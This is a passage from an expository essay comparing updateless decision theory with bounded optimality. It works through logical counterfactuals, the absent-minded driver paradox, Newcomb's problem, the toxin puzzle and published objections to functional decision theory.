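M is hard to define because S is a fixed piece of code. If S pays on the input "heads", then "S refuses on heads" is logically false, like "7 × 8 = 57". M must still specify what Omega would have predicted if S refused. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions "logical counterfactuals" and reported in 2015 that nobody had formalized them satisfactorily. One approach is to draw a graph of the world with logical as well as causal links, then change the output of the node that represents the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein found it unclear how to represent the logical links, or how a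 change at one node should spread to the rest. According to LessWrong's entry, logical uncertainty is still unformalized, and a UDT agent needs probabilities for its own acts to calculate which acts to perform.

Choosing policies does not remove the need for M. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a variant of their blackmail case in which the researcher has the agent's original source code, and the agent can modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A version of causal decision theory that selects whole policies still pays, because it assumes that nothing the agent does now can affect the researcher's forecast, which came from an old copy of the code. A UDT agent refuses because it treats the copy's decision and its own as outputs of the same algorithm.

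The same assumption determines whether UDT1.1 pays in counterfactual mugging. If Omega's prediction is independent of f under M, a policy of paying costs the agent $50 on average and gains it nothing, so UDT1.1 chooses a policy of refusing.

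## Where do the two kinds of choice agree, and where do they differ?

Bounded optimality and UDT1.1 both score complete plans by their average utility and choose one with the highest score. The table compares the two calculations.

| | Bounded optimality | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the choice | A program | A map from inputs to outputs |
| Candidates | Every program that the machine can run | Every map from possible inputs to possible outputs |
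| Chooser | A designer outside the environment | The agent's own algorithm |
| Prior | The designer's | The agent's, which it never revises |
| Computing cost | A slow program acts late and scores less; the designer's search is free | None |
| How the world depends on the choice | Through the program's acts and their timing | Through the agent's acts and through anything that depends logically on its algorithm |

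Both choices are ex ante, but in different senses. A designer picks the program before switching the machine on, whereas a UDT1.1 agent compares the maps while running, often after it has made an observation.

The classical theory already chooses among policies, since Russell and Subramanian's perfectly rational agent function, f_opt, is the best of all policies on the designer's prior. Bounded optimality adds only the restriction to policies that some program on the machine can produce.

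In this respect, UDT1.1 is closer to perfect rationality than to bounded optimality, because both UDT1.1 and perfect rationality compare all the maps and ignore running time. Unlike perfect rationality, UDT1.1 allows the world to depend on the agent's algorithm in ways other than through the agent's acts (last row of the table).

### Full memory and a world that responds only to acts

Russell and Subramanian can describe perfect rationality either as choosing the best act at every instant or as having the best agent function, because the two coincide under certain conditions. The first section showed this for an agent that makes one observation and then acts once. When an agent acts several times, its earlier acts can change what it observes later, so the argument needs another step.

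Suppose an agent can pay $4 for a ticket that is worth either $10 or nothing, with equal probability. Before deciding, it can pay $1 for a test that is right 90% of the time, whichever kind of ticket it is. There are six plans:

- Skip the test and don't buy: $0.
- Skip the test and buy: $5 − $4 = $1.
- Take the test and buy whatever the result: $5 − $4 − $1 = $0.
- Take the test and never buy: −$1.
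- Take the test and buy only after a good result: 0.5 × ($9 − $4) − $1 = $1.50.
- Take the test and buy only after a bad result: 0.5 × ($1 − $4) − $1 = −$2.50.

The fifth plan is best. An agent that updates and chooses one act at a time also follows it. After a good result the ticket is worth $9, so the agent buys it. After a bad result the ticket is worth $1, so the agent doesn't. Before the test, the agent can foresee both choices, so it values testing at $1.50 and buying without a test at $1.

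The general argument works the same way. Let h be everything the agent has observed and done up to some point. The expected utility of a policy is then

P(h) × (expected utility from h onwards) + (contribution of all the histories that do not pass through h).

The act that the policy prescribes at h affects only the expected utility from h onwards. So if P(h) is above zero, the act that most improves the policy's score is also the one that looks best to an agent that has updated on h. An updating agent that starts with the last acts and works backwards arrives at a policy with the highest ex ante score.

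This requires the agent to remember everything it has observed and done, so that it never confuses h with a different history. It also requires the environment to respond only to the agent's acts. Otherwise, what the policy prescribes at h could change P(h), as in the blackmail case, or the payoffs in histories that never reach h, as in counterfactual mugging.

Game theorists call the memory condition "perfect recall". Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, cite the standard result that for an agent with perfect recall, the optimal strategies are exactly the time-consistent ones. A strategy is time consistent if the agent never reaches a point where a different strategy for the rest of the problem would give it a higher expected payoff.

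They also prove that the equivalence holds under some kinds of forgetting. For example, an agent can forget which act it performed earlier, because it can infer the act from its plan. The equivalence can fail if the agent forgets something it had learned about a chance event. An organization whose members share the same interests can have this problem even if every member has a perfect memory. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein's (1997) reply to critics, describes an officer who can see a battlefield and an artillery officer who can't. What the army as a whole should do depends on whether the first officer can send the second a new order, even if he can't describe the enemy's position.

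The resemblance between bounded optimality and UDT has no practical effect when the agent has perfect recall and the environment responds only to its acts. In that case, a UDT agent, an updating agent and a perfectly rational agent function with the same prior and utility function all achieve the same score. A bounded-optimal program also achieves it if its machine is fast enough, and any shortfall is due to the machine's limits.

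Paul Christiano made a related point in a comment on *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (IAFF-User-111, 2015), a post about UDT and training agents by reward. He wrote that to distinguish UDT or evidential decision theory from causal decision theory, one has to consider what choosing a policy implies beyond the causal effects of following it.

### The absent-minded driver

A limit on memory can make the best plan differ from the best act even if nothing in the world predicts the agent. Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is a driver who sits in a bar planning his trip home. He gets 0 if he leaves the highway at the first exit, which leads to a disastrous area, 4 if he leaves at the second, which leads home, and 1 if he passes both and spends the night in a motel. The driver knows he is absent-minded, so that when he comes to an exit, he can't tell which one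 it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

Suppose the driver can't randomize. If he plans to exit, he leaves the highway at the first exit and gets 0, so he plans to continue and expects a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that his plan takes him past both, so he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving now therefore seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and he wants to change his plan.

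Neither the driver's preferences nor his information has changed, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. But if he reasons like this every time, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. His reasoning is also circular, because if he realizes that he would have left at the first exit, he must conclude that he is still there, in which case he should continue.

He can do better by randomizing. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The value of the plan is

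4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The mathematician John Isbell had shown in 1957 that randomizing at each decision can beat every deterministic strategy only if the agent can pass through the same indistinguishable situation twice.

The conflict remains. Suppose the driver reaches an exit and thinks there is a probability α that it is the first. If he now considers continuing with probability p at this exit and any later one, he expects

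α × [4p(1 − p) + p²] + (1 − α) × [4(1 − p) + p].

This is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), or at p = 0 if that fraction is negative. With α = 1, the best p is 2/3, which matches his plan. But under that plan he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so α should be 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6, and the best p is then 1/3.

By this calculation, switching to continuing with probability 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. In fact, a driver who always continues with that probability averages only 1, a quarter less than he would have earned under the original plan.

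### Counting trips and counting visits

Suppose the driver follows the plan on 90 trips. On average, 30 trips end at the first exit and earn nothing, 20 end at home and earn 80 in total, and 40 end at the motel and earn 40 in total. The total is 120, or 4/3 per trip. He visits the first exit 90 times and the second 60 times. If he notes his eventual payoff at each of these 150 visits, the notes average 1.6, because a trip that passes the first exit counts twice and a trip that ends there counts once.

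1.6 is therefore a correct average over visits, but the driver receives a payoff only once per trip. The re-evaluation also changes p at both exits but keeps α at 0.6, even though α depends on p. A commenter on Wei Dai's LessWrong post about the problem let α vary as 1/(1 + p) and found that the average over visits is then highest at about p = 0.53. This value of p is still not the best plan, because the average counts some trips twice.

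Piccione and Rubinstein also look for a value of p that the driver would not want to change at an exit, given the α that it implies. The only such value is 4/9. The table shows what a driver earns if he applies each rule at every exit.

| Rule | p | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the plan | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Maximize the average over visits, with α depending on p | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Find the p that re-evaluation leaves unchanged | 4/9 | 1.19 |
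| Re-evaluate the plan with α fixed at 0.6 | 1/3 | 1.00 |

α may still be meaningful. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replace the driver with a passenger who has the same bad memory but no control over the car, which continues with probability 1/2 at each exit. At the start and again at each exit, someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits.

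At the start, the passenger thinks the car will pass both exits with probability 1/4, so a ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, he thinks he is at the first with probability 2/3 and at the second with probability 1/3. The probability that the car will pass both is then 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so a ticket gains $3.33 on average. Buying at every exit is a good policy and earns $5 per trip on average, because he buys a second ticket only on trips where the car has already passed the first exit. He is right to count visits because he makes a separate bet at each one.

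### What does the driver control?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and at an exit, but deny that there is any inconsistency. In their view, the driver at an exit can determine only what he does at that exit, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. He also knows that he follows the same reasoning at both exits.

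Piccione and Rubinstein had worked through the same idea in their original paper. Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit and sets α at 0.6. The two acts then have these values:

- Exit now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continue now: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.6.

He is indifferent between them, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal strategy passes this test in any decision problem of this kind, if the agent sets its beliefs by counting visits.

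But a strategy can pass the test without being optimal. Suppose leaving at the first exit pays 1, leaving at the second pays 0 and passing both pays 2. The best plan is to continue at both exits. A driver who always exits also passes the test, because if he continued now, he would expect to leave at the next exit and get 0 instead of 1. In the original problem, no strategy passes if drivers can't randomize, because whichever action a driver always takes, he would rather take the other.

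Aumann and colleagues reply that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his acts only at the planning stage, so he has to plan first. The test at the exit then confirms the plan. Their argument therefore supports choosing a policy in advance, although it tests the policy one act at a time.

Piccione and Rubinstein did not accept that this was the only correct way to model the driver. Aumann and colleagues had objected that controlling one's behaviour at another exit would take a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked in return what mysterious process would lead the driver to believe that changing his present act is no evidence about what he will do when identical circumstances arise again.

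They also restated the problem for a driver who runs a program at each exit to compute his strategy. He can then follow the program's answer, or erase the program and install another that continues with a given probability from then on. He may calculate a higher expected payoff for replacing the program, even though it seems irrational to erase a program that computes the rational strategy. For example, if the program's answer is to continue with probability 2/3 and the replacement continues with probability 1/3, a driver who believes that he kept the program at any earlier exit will calculate an expected payoff of 1.6 for keeping it and 1.8 for replacing it.

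Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues against describing the problem this way, because a correct description would never make two decisions on the same path indistinguishable to the person making them. He models the driver as two agents. Either may act first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. Their only symmetric equilibrium is for both to continue with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the model also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. That equilibrium has an average payoff of 2, which is more than any strategy can achieve in the original problem.

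Most of the replies Piccione and Rubinstein survey make the original plan consistent by restricting what the driver can reconsider or control at an exit. Milano and Perea instead say that most papers find the plan is no longer optimal once the driver has seen an exit and updated. They propose that the driver should first reason about how absent-minded he is. Piccione and Rubinstein had earlier admitted that they were still confused about how to resolve the paradox, although they thought committing to the plan was obviously the right rule of behaviour.

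One of their diagnoses also bears on Newcomb's problem. In Savage's theory, a state of the world does not depend on the agent's act. "Being at the second exit" is not a state in this sense, because the driver is there only if he continued at the first. The contents of Newcomb's opaque box raise the same difficulty if they depend on how the agent chooses. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) approach this parallel through the agent's beliefs. They study when a causal reasoner would follow the best policy because it thinks it may be inside the predictor's simulation, where its act still affects what goes into the box.

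### The two theories agree about the driver

A designer can treat the driver's bad memory as a property of the machine. Suppose the machine's internal state resets after every act. Perfect rationality doesn't take this limit into account, so its agent function continues at the first exit, leaves at the second and scores 4. No program on the machine can implement that function, because the program receives the same observation in the same internal state at both exits.

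The best deterministic program always continues and scores 1. If the observation at each exit includes a fresh random number, a program can continue on two thirds of the numbers and score 4/3. With one bit of lasting memory, it could score 4. The designer finds p = 2/3 by scoring complete trips, without needing α.

UDT gives the same answer. In his post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai writes a world program that runs the agent's algorithm S on a random string i. If S returns "exit", the payoff is 0. Otherwise the world program runs S on another random string j, and the payoff is 4 if S returns "exit" and 1 if it doesn't. The average payoff over all pairs of strings is highest if S exits on one third of the strings. S has to choose the same third at both exits, so it needs to compare whole maps from strings to actions, as UDT1.1 does.

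Dai considers it a weakness that UDT gives the right decision without using the probability of being at the first exit. A driver at an exit presumably has some belief about which one it is, and UDT does not explain what that belief is for.

According to LessWrong's entry *Absent minded driver dilemma*, the case is unusual among Newcomb-like problems because the two decisions are correlated only through the agent's limited memory, with no outside predictor. For the same reason, bounded optimality can handle it without a concept of logical dependence. The program runs twice in the environment, and each run affects the world through an ordinary act. In counterfactual mugging, the run that earns the $10,000 happens inside Omega's prediction, and Russell and Subramanian's transition function has no input for that run.

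### Are UDT's strategies maps or programs?

The first row of the table may overstate the difference between choosing a program in bounded optimality and choosing a map in updateless decision theory. In a discussion with McAllister and Dai, Vladimir Nesov objected to McAllister's description of a strategy as a map from inputs to outputs. He argued that a strategy can be interactive: it takes an input and produces an output, and the environment then prepares another input that depends on that output. He suggested that the agent's strategy is itself a program.

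In Nesov's version, the mathematical intuition takes two programs as input, a candidate strategy B and a candidate world history Y. It returns the probability that if the agent's program behaves like B, the world program behaves like Y.

McAllister asked what could determine an algorithm's output other than its source code and the input it remembers. Dai added that an input in UDT1.1 contains the agent's entire memory and its current perceptions. A single map can therefore cover an interaction of any length, just as one table could list a reply to every possible sequence of moves in chess. Nesov agreed that this works too. Russell and Subramanian's agent functions handle interaction the same way, taking the whole history of observations as input.

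Programs have an advantage if the agent's memory has no known limit. There are then infinitely many possible inputs and maps from inputs to outputs. McAllister pointed out that an agent can't find the best map by calculating the expected utility of each. Nesov answered that any infinite object in a problem comes with a finite description, which the agent can try to transform into a finite description of the solution. Russell and Subramanian avoid the difficulty because only finitely many programs can fit on their machine.

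Nesov also suggested that the agent might not need to choose a whole strategy. Each copy could decide only its present act and treat the other copies as part of the environment, much as Aumann and colleagues' driver treats his behaviour at the other exit. Dai replied that he had taken this approach in UDT1 and had given it up because of the problem in which the two copies must choose different letters. Nesov thought Dai had been wrong to assume that the two copies must reason symmetrically, but he had no general method for working out which copy would choose which letter.

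UDT would not become a form of bounded optimality even if its strategies were programs. Nesov's formula depends on whether the agent behaves like B, and it includes neither a machine to run B nor a penalty for delay. The first section's program that simulates a million coin tosses before taking the $20 bill would therefore count as the same strategy as one that takes the bill immediately, even if the offer expired during the simulation.

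## If a program is the best one to install, is it rational to act as it does?

The plan with the best average score may require an act that looks bad when the time comes, such as handing $100 to Omega after losing the toss. Someone can agree that the plan was the best one to adopt and still doubt that the act is rational. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether following the best plan makes an act rational, mostly with examples about promises, threats and deterrence.

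### The builder's argument

McAllister explains the case for paying Omega by considering someone who builds an agent and receives whatever it earns. If the builder knows that Omega will toss its coin with probability r, a program that pays is worth r × $4,950 more than one that refuses, so the builder should install it however small r is. McAllister applies the same reasoning to every other problem the agent might meet and concludes that the builder can't do better than installing UDT. The program will contain the probabilities the builder accepts now, because the builder has to write it now.

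The agent's own reasons for paying are harder to explain. Once it has seen the coin, paying loses $100 and changes nothing else. McAllister suggests three possibilities. The agent might regard all the possible worlds as equally real and act for the sake of all of them. It might believe that only one world is actual but still care about the others, and be glad that Omega would have paid out in one of them. Or it might care only about doing the right act in the actual world, with the right act defined as the one that maximizes a fixed function the builder wrote into it. McAllister compares this last agent to a deontologist, someone who judges acts by whether they are right and not by their consequences.

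An agent that cares only about rightness gives up nothing it values when it pays. But the builder wants money, so this picture explains the payment by giving the agent different values from the builder's. It doesn't give an agent that has seen the coin and wants money in the actual world any reason to pay. McAllister presents it as a way to imagine a UDT agent from the inside and doesn't claim that it supports the theory.

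### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Causal decision theorists can accept the builder's argument. As the first section noted, their own theory recommends installing a one-boxing program if the predictor has not yet examined it. They disagree with one-boxers about what an agent should do once the predictor has filled the boxes.

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, hold that a rational person asks, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. By this test, an agent facing Newcomb's boxes should take both.

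One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the philosopher David Lewis replied for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million. He argued that their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the million for people who would choose irrationally.

The table below shows both sides of the argument for a hypothetical 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers who face a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

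| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 99 people get $1,000,000 each | 1 person gets $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

One-boxers do far better on average, but in each column of the table two-boxers get $1,000 more. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. Nearly all the one-boxers, but almost none of the two-boxers, had the opportunity to take a million. A designer who installs a program before the forecast is choosing a row of the table, whereas an agent in front of the boxes is already in one of the columns, even if it doesn't know which.

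It is hard to say which comparison is fair. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Erica says that long-run riches are evidence of rationality if people face the same choice repeatedly and always choose the same way. Chloe objects that this compares people who had different opportunities, and Erica presses her to say which comparison she would accept.

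Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff. Two-boxers say that a predictor can reward irrationality, and he shows that one-boxers can consistently deny it. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that evidential theory calls irrational, and nothing if neither choice is irrational:

- If one-boxing were the irrational choice, it would be strong evidence of a million, and so it would be rational.
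- If two-boxing were the irrational choice, the same would be true of two-boxing.
- If the choices were equally good, there would never be a million, and two-boxing would be better by $1,000.

Each supposition contradicts itself, so by evidential standards nobody can expect such a predictor to exist. *Richness and rationality* also argues that the taunt doesn't settle the debate. Wells agrees that causal theorists have a good answer to the taunt, but claims that a similar one succeeds against evidential theory in another problem.

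### Rational to acquire, irrational to act on

The philosopher David Gauthier, whom Soares and Fallenstein credit with an early version of policy selection, tried to show that it is rational for people to keep promises even when breaking them would benefit them more. If people can partly see each other's intentions, they will exclude promise-breakers from useful agreements, so it is better to be trustworthy. To get from the best disposition to the rational act, Gauthier added the principle that if a disposition is the best one to have, acts that result from it are rational.

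In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) rejects Gauthier's principle. He imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The other makes himself into someone who ignores threats, which is his only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. Gauthier's principle implies that it is rational to refuse him the coconut and die.

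Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later added the condition that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit answered that the disposition might have saved the man's life earlier, in which case he meets the condition and Gauthier's view would still imply that he should refuse. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be beneficial at the time of the act. The man could then rationally hand over the coconut, but the defence of keeping promises would fail, because being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement and often disadvantages them when they have to keep it.

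UDT resembles Gauthier's original view. It evaluates a policy using the prior, and an agent should still follow that policy when it finds itself in a case where the policy does badly.

Parfit also points out that the ordinary self-interest theory, which judges each act by its own expected benefit, implies that people should acquire the best dispositions, because acquiring a disposition is itself an act. Gauthier agrees that people should acquire them, and the two views differ only about whether the later acts are rational. The benefits of the disposition therefore can't show which view is right. The same objection applies to the builder's argument. A causal theorist and a defender of UDT may both install a one-boxing program, so its earnings are no evidence for either one's view of whether one-boxing is rational.

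Parfit's other main example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him. The robber sees him take it and knows what it does. While insane, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational. Burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, but Gauthier's principle still counts it as rational.

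This example is less damaging to UDT. The robber responds to the drug, not to a forecast about the manuscripts, so the man would do better with a policy of taking the drug and sparing the manuscripts, if he could follow it. Omega responds to a forecast of the payment itself, so if the forecast is always right, no one with a policy of refusing to pay gets the $10,000. Parfit's description of the bad acts as unwelcome side effects of a good disposition fits the manuscripts better than the payment.

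### Intending to drink a toxin

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a billionaire who offers someone $1,000,000 for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether the person has the intention. If he does, the money will be in his bank account by 10 a.m., hours before the time to drink, and he is free to change his mind. The contract rules out hypnosis and outside incentives, such as a promise to give away all his money if he doesn't drink.

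The million is surprisingly hard to win. Someone who understands the offer has excellent reasons to intend to drink the toxin, but he knows that he will have no reason to drink it once the money has arrived or failed to arrive. He therefore expects not to drink it, and so he doesn't intend to. Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions based on reasons for acting, and that people can't intend whatever they want, just as they can't believe whatever they want.

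A designer can avoid this difficulty by installing the disposition directly. A person might avoid it by adopting the philosopher Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", the view that it is rational to follow through on a plan even when one of its steps has become harmful. A resolute person can intend to drink because he expects to carry out his plan. He becomes a millionaire and is ill for a day, while someone who can't form the intention stays healthy and gets nothing.

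But Kavka's scanner detects an intention at midnight, rather than predicting an action as Newcomb's predictor does. Kavka stipulates that there is no evidence that winners have to drink. Someone who sincerely intended to drink and then changed his mind would get the best outcome. Drinking is part of the best policy only if the scanner could detect that a change of mind was coming.

### Objections to functional decision theory

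Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT), which, like UDT, compares the possible outputs of the agent's algorithm. They argue that FDT agents get more utility than causal or evidential agents. They say it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their daughter because following it might make her worse off.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why a paper defending functional decision theory (FDT) didn't persuade him when he refereed it for a journal. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. The blackmailer predicts people's responses extremely well, though not infallibly, and the victim is sure that nothing similar will happen again. FDT says not to pay, because people who don't pay rarely receive such demands. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the demand has already arrived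 and the victim can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises both sides accept.

He also disputes the claim about utility. Among people who have received the demand, those who pay do far better. FDT agents come out ahead only if one counts the demands they never receive, which amounts to asking what an engineer should build to get the most utility over the agent's lifetime. Schwarz thinks that this is a reasonable question, but he gives several reasons why the answer might not be FDT:

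- Someone might punish FDT agents by giving them worse options than everyone else.
- An engineer can change what an agent wants instead of how it decides. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, so blackmailers will avoid it too. McAllister's builder could likewise install a causal agent that enjoys giving money to Omega.
- FDT can recommend an act for the sake of something the engineer can't affect. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, and he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. An engineer who designed only the son would gain nothing from this, because the father has already acted.

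A reader objected that an infallible blackmailer would never make a demand of an FDT agent, so the agent could never do worse by refusing. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors. He preferred to test theories by their results across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent got into them, but said he couldn't prove that this test was better.

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz points out that a causal theorist will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

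MacAskill (2019) presents a higher-stakes case, "Bomb", in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if the agent takes that box. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that the agent would take the right box. It errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. It left a note saying it had predicted that the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

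FDT recommends the left box. MacAskill objects that this violates his principle of "Guaranteed Payoffs", under which an agent that is certain what each act would bring about should take the act with the highest payoff.

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replied that a decision problem must include the process that puts agents into it, and that one should judge policies by the probabilities of that whole process. A policy of taking the right box costs $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking the left box costs nothing except in one case in 10²⁴, when the agent burns to death. The left box is therefore better ex ante unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶.

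Another reader noticed that the result depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left contains a bomb. UDT would then agree with MacAskill. His objection works only if the predictor simulated the agent's response to seeing the bomb.

MacAskill traces much of the dispute to a confusion between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Checkmate determines who wins at chess, but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. He regards causal and evidential decision theory as criteria for judging acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that FDT is a good procedure to run. He prefers a "global" causal theory that evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their effects. On this theory, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma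 can be the right act even when a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can tell who will cooperate.

He adds that a human brain could not calculate expected utilities at every moment, so the best procedure for it would be a collection of heuristics that take little computation, rather than any of these theories. Russell and Subramanian expect bounded-optimal programs to be similar.

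MacAskill's remaining objections concern the link between the agent and the predictor. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. It isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT would apparently recommend two-boxing, although the usual reasons for one-boxing don't seem to depend on how the predictor works. He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and omit it wherever an ordinary one shows it. Whether the two calculators compute the same thing depends on what the minus sign means in that country.

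The builder's argument avoids some of this trouble. A builder who acts before the forecast needs to know only whether installing a different program would change the forecast. If the predictor looks only at nationality, a different program wouldn't change it, and the builder should install a two-boxer.

### Theories of commitment

One recent proposal is to read FDT and UDT as theories of commitment, not of rational action. Most people agree that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing a blackmailer who can foresee the refusal. An agent could make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It would then act much as FDT recommends while admitting that some of its acts are irrational. In "Bomb", it would take the left box and consider itself extremely unlucky.

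On this reading, Parfit and MacAskill are right that the best commitment can require an irrational act. But Kavka's puzzle suggests that a person may not be able to form a commitment just because having it would be beneficial. Defenders of the proposal regard whether people can do this as an empirical question about psychology, and point out that people often do what they told themselves to do the day before.

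Timing is also a problem, because a causal agent has a reason to commit itself only if doing so can affect a forecast. It would still pay in Soares and Fallenstein's second blackmail case, where the forecast comes from an old copy of its code, but a UDT agent would refuse. Defenders answer that this hardly matters for people, since nobody has yet predicted them accurately enough to distinguish committing from adopting FDT outright.

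### Which side does bounded optimality take?

Russell and Subramanian claim that bounded-optimal systems are desirable, that designers can construct them, and that AI can usefully be defined as the study of them. These claims leave open whether a bounded-optimal program's individual acts are rational. Russell and Subramanian's formula assigns values only to whole programs.

A chess program shows why the two judgements can differ. The best program for a slow machine may evaluate positions with a quick rule that works well on average but fails badly in a few. When the program blunders in one of those positions, the move is bad even though the program is still the best one to install.

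If bounded optimality is only a standard of design, both sides of the dispute can accept it. A causal theorist can say that a one-boxing program is bounded-optimal, given a suitable model of the environment, and that two-boxing is still the rational act. Bounded optimality then resembles UDT only in how it scores plans, because UDT also implies that the agent should pay after it has seen the coin.

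Lewis, Howes and Singh extend bounded optimality by saying that a bounded agent should do whatever the best program for its machine would do. This is a claim about acts, and it has the same form as Gauthier's principle. It makes bounded optimality much more like UDT, but also open to Parfit's and MacAskill's objections.

On Russell's later view, rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, so the dispute would not arise for real machines. The causal theorist would have no rational act to contrast with the best program. UDT's advice to the agent would also be meaningless, though its ranking of policies would still make sense.

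On any of these readings, a chess blunder differs from a payment to Omega. The program blunders because it can't find the better move in time, and on a faster machine the best program might find it. A UDT agent pays even though it already knows that refusing would leave it $100 richer, and faster hardware would not change its decision.

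## What happens when a predictor can run or read the program?

A designer who only wants the program that earns the most can ignore the dispute about which acts are rational. But the designer still needs a model that assigns the right earnings to each program, and getting those earnings right is harder if a predictor runs the program or reads its code before the program acts.

### An environment that depends on the program

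In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, the environment's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's current act:

X(t+1) = f_e(A(t), X(t)).

Suppose a designer models Newcomb's problem this way. At time 0 the agent does nothing while the predictor prepares the opaque box, and at time 1 the agent chooses. A one-boxing program and a two-boxing program both start from X(0) and both perform the null act at time 0. For both of them, therefore,

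X(1) = f_e(null, X(0)).

The contents of the opaque box are part of X(1), so they are the same whichever program the designer installs.

Adding uncertainty about the environment doesn't help. The designer can include one environment in which the box is full and another in which it is empty, but their probabilities under the prior p(E) don't depend on the program. To describe a predictor that examines the program l, the designer has to add a dependence on l. The transition function could take l as a third input, or the prior could become p(E | l). In either case, each program faces its own environment, E_l, and the designer looks for the program with the highest V(l, M, E_l).

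UDT's world programs have allowed a predictor to run or read the agent's program from the start. In the code for counterfactual mugging in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the function that makes Omega's prediction takes S, the agent's own program, as an input. Dai leaves out the body of this function, which the agent has to inspect to work out how accurate the function is.

### Newcomb's problem in three encodings

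The three encodings below are illustrations and don't come from either theory's original papers. In each, the transparent box holds $1,000 and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing.

The simplest encoding gives the opaque box a fixed probability p of being full. A one-boxing program then earns p × $1,000,000 on average, and a two-boxing program earns $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

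If the predictor does examine the program, a designer who uses this encoding will also misjudge what the program will earn. Suppose the designer has watched 100 one-boxers, found 99 full boxes and set p at 0.99. The two-boxing program's expected payoff in the model is then $991,000. But once the designer installs it, a predictor that is right 99% of the time will usually leave the box empty, and the program will average $11,000.

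Another encoding makes the contents depend on the program's output. If the predictor forecasts this output correctly with probability q, the values are

one-boxing: q × $1,000,000

two-boxing: (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if q is greater than 0.5005, as in the first section's evidential calculation. This encoding needs the extended definition, with a separate E_l for each program.

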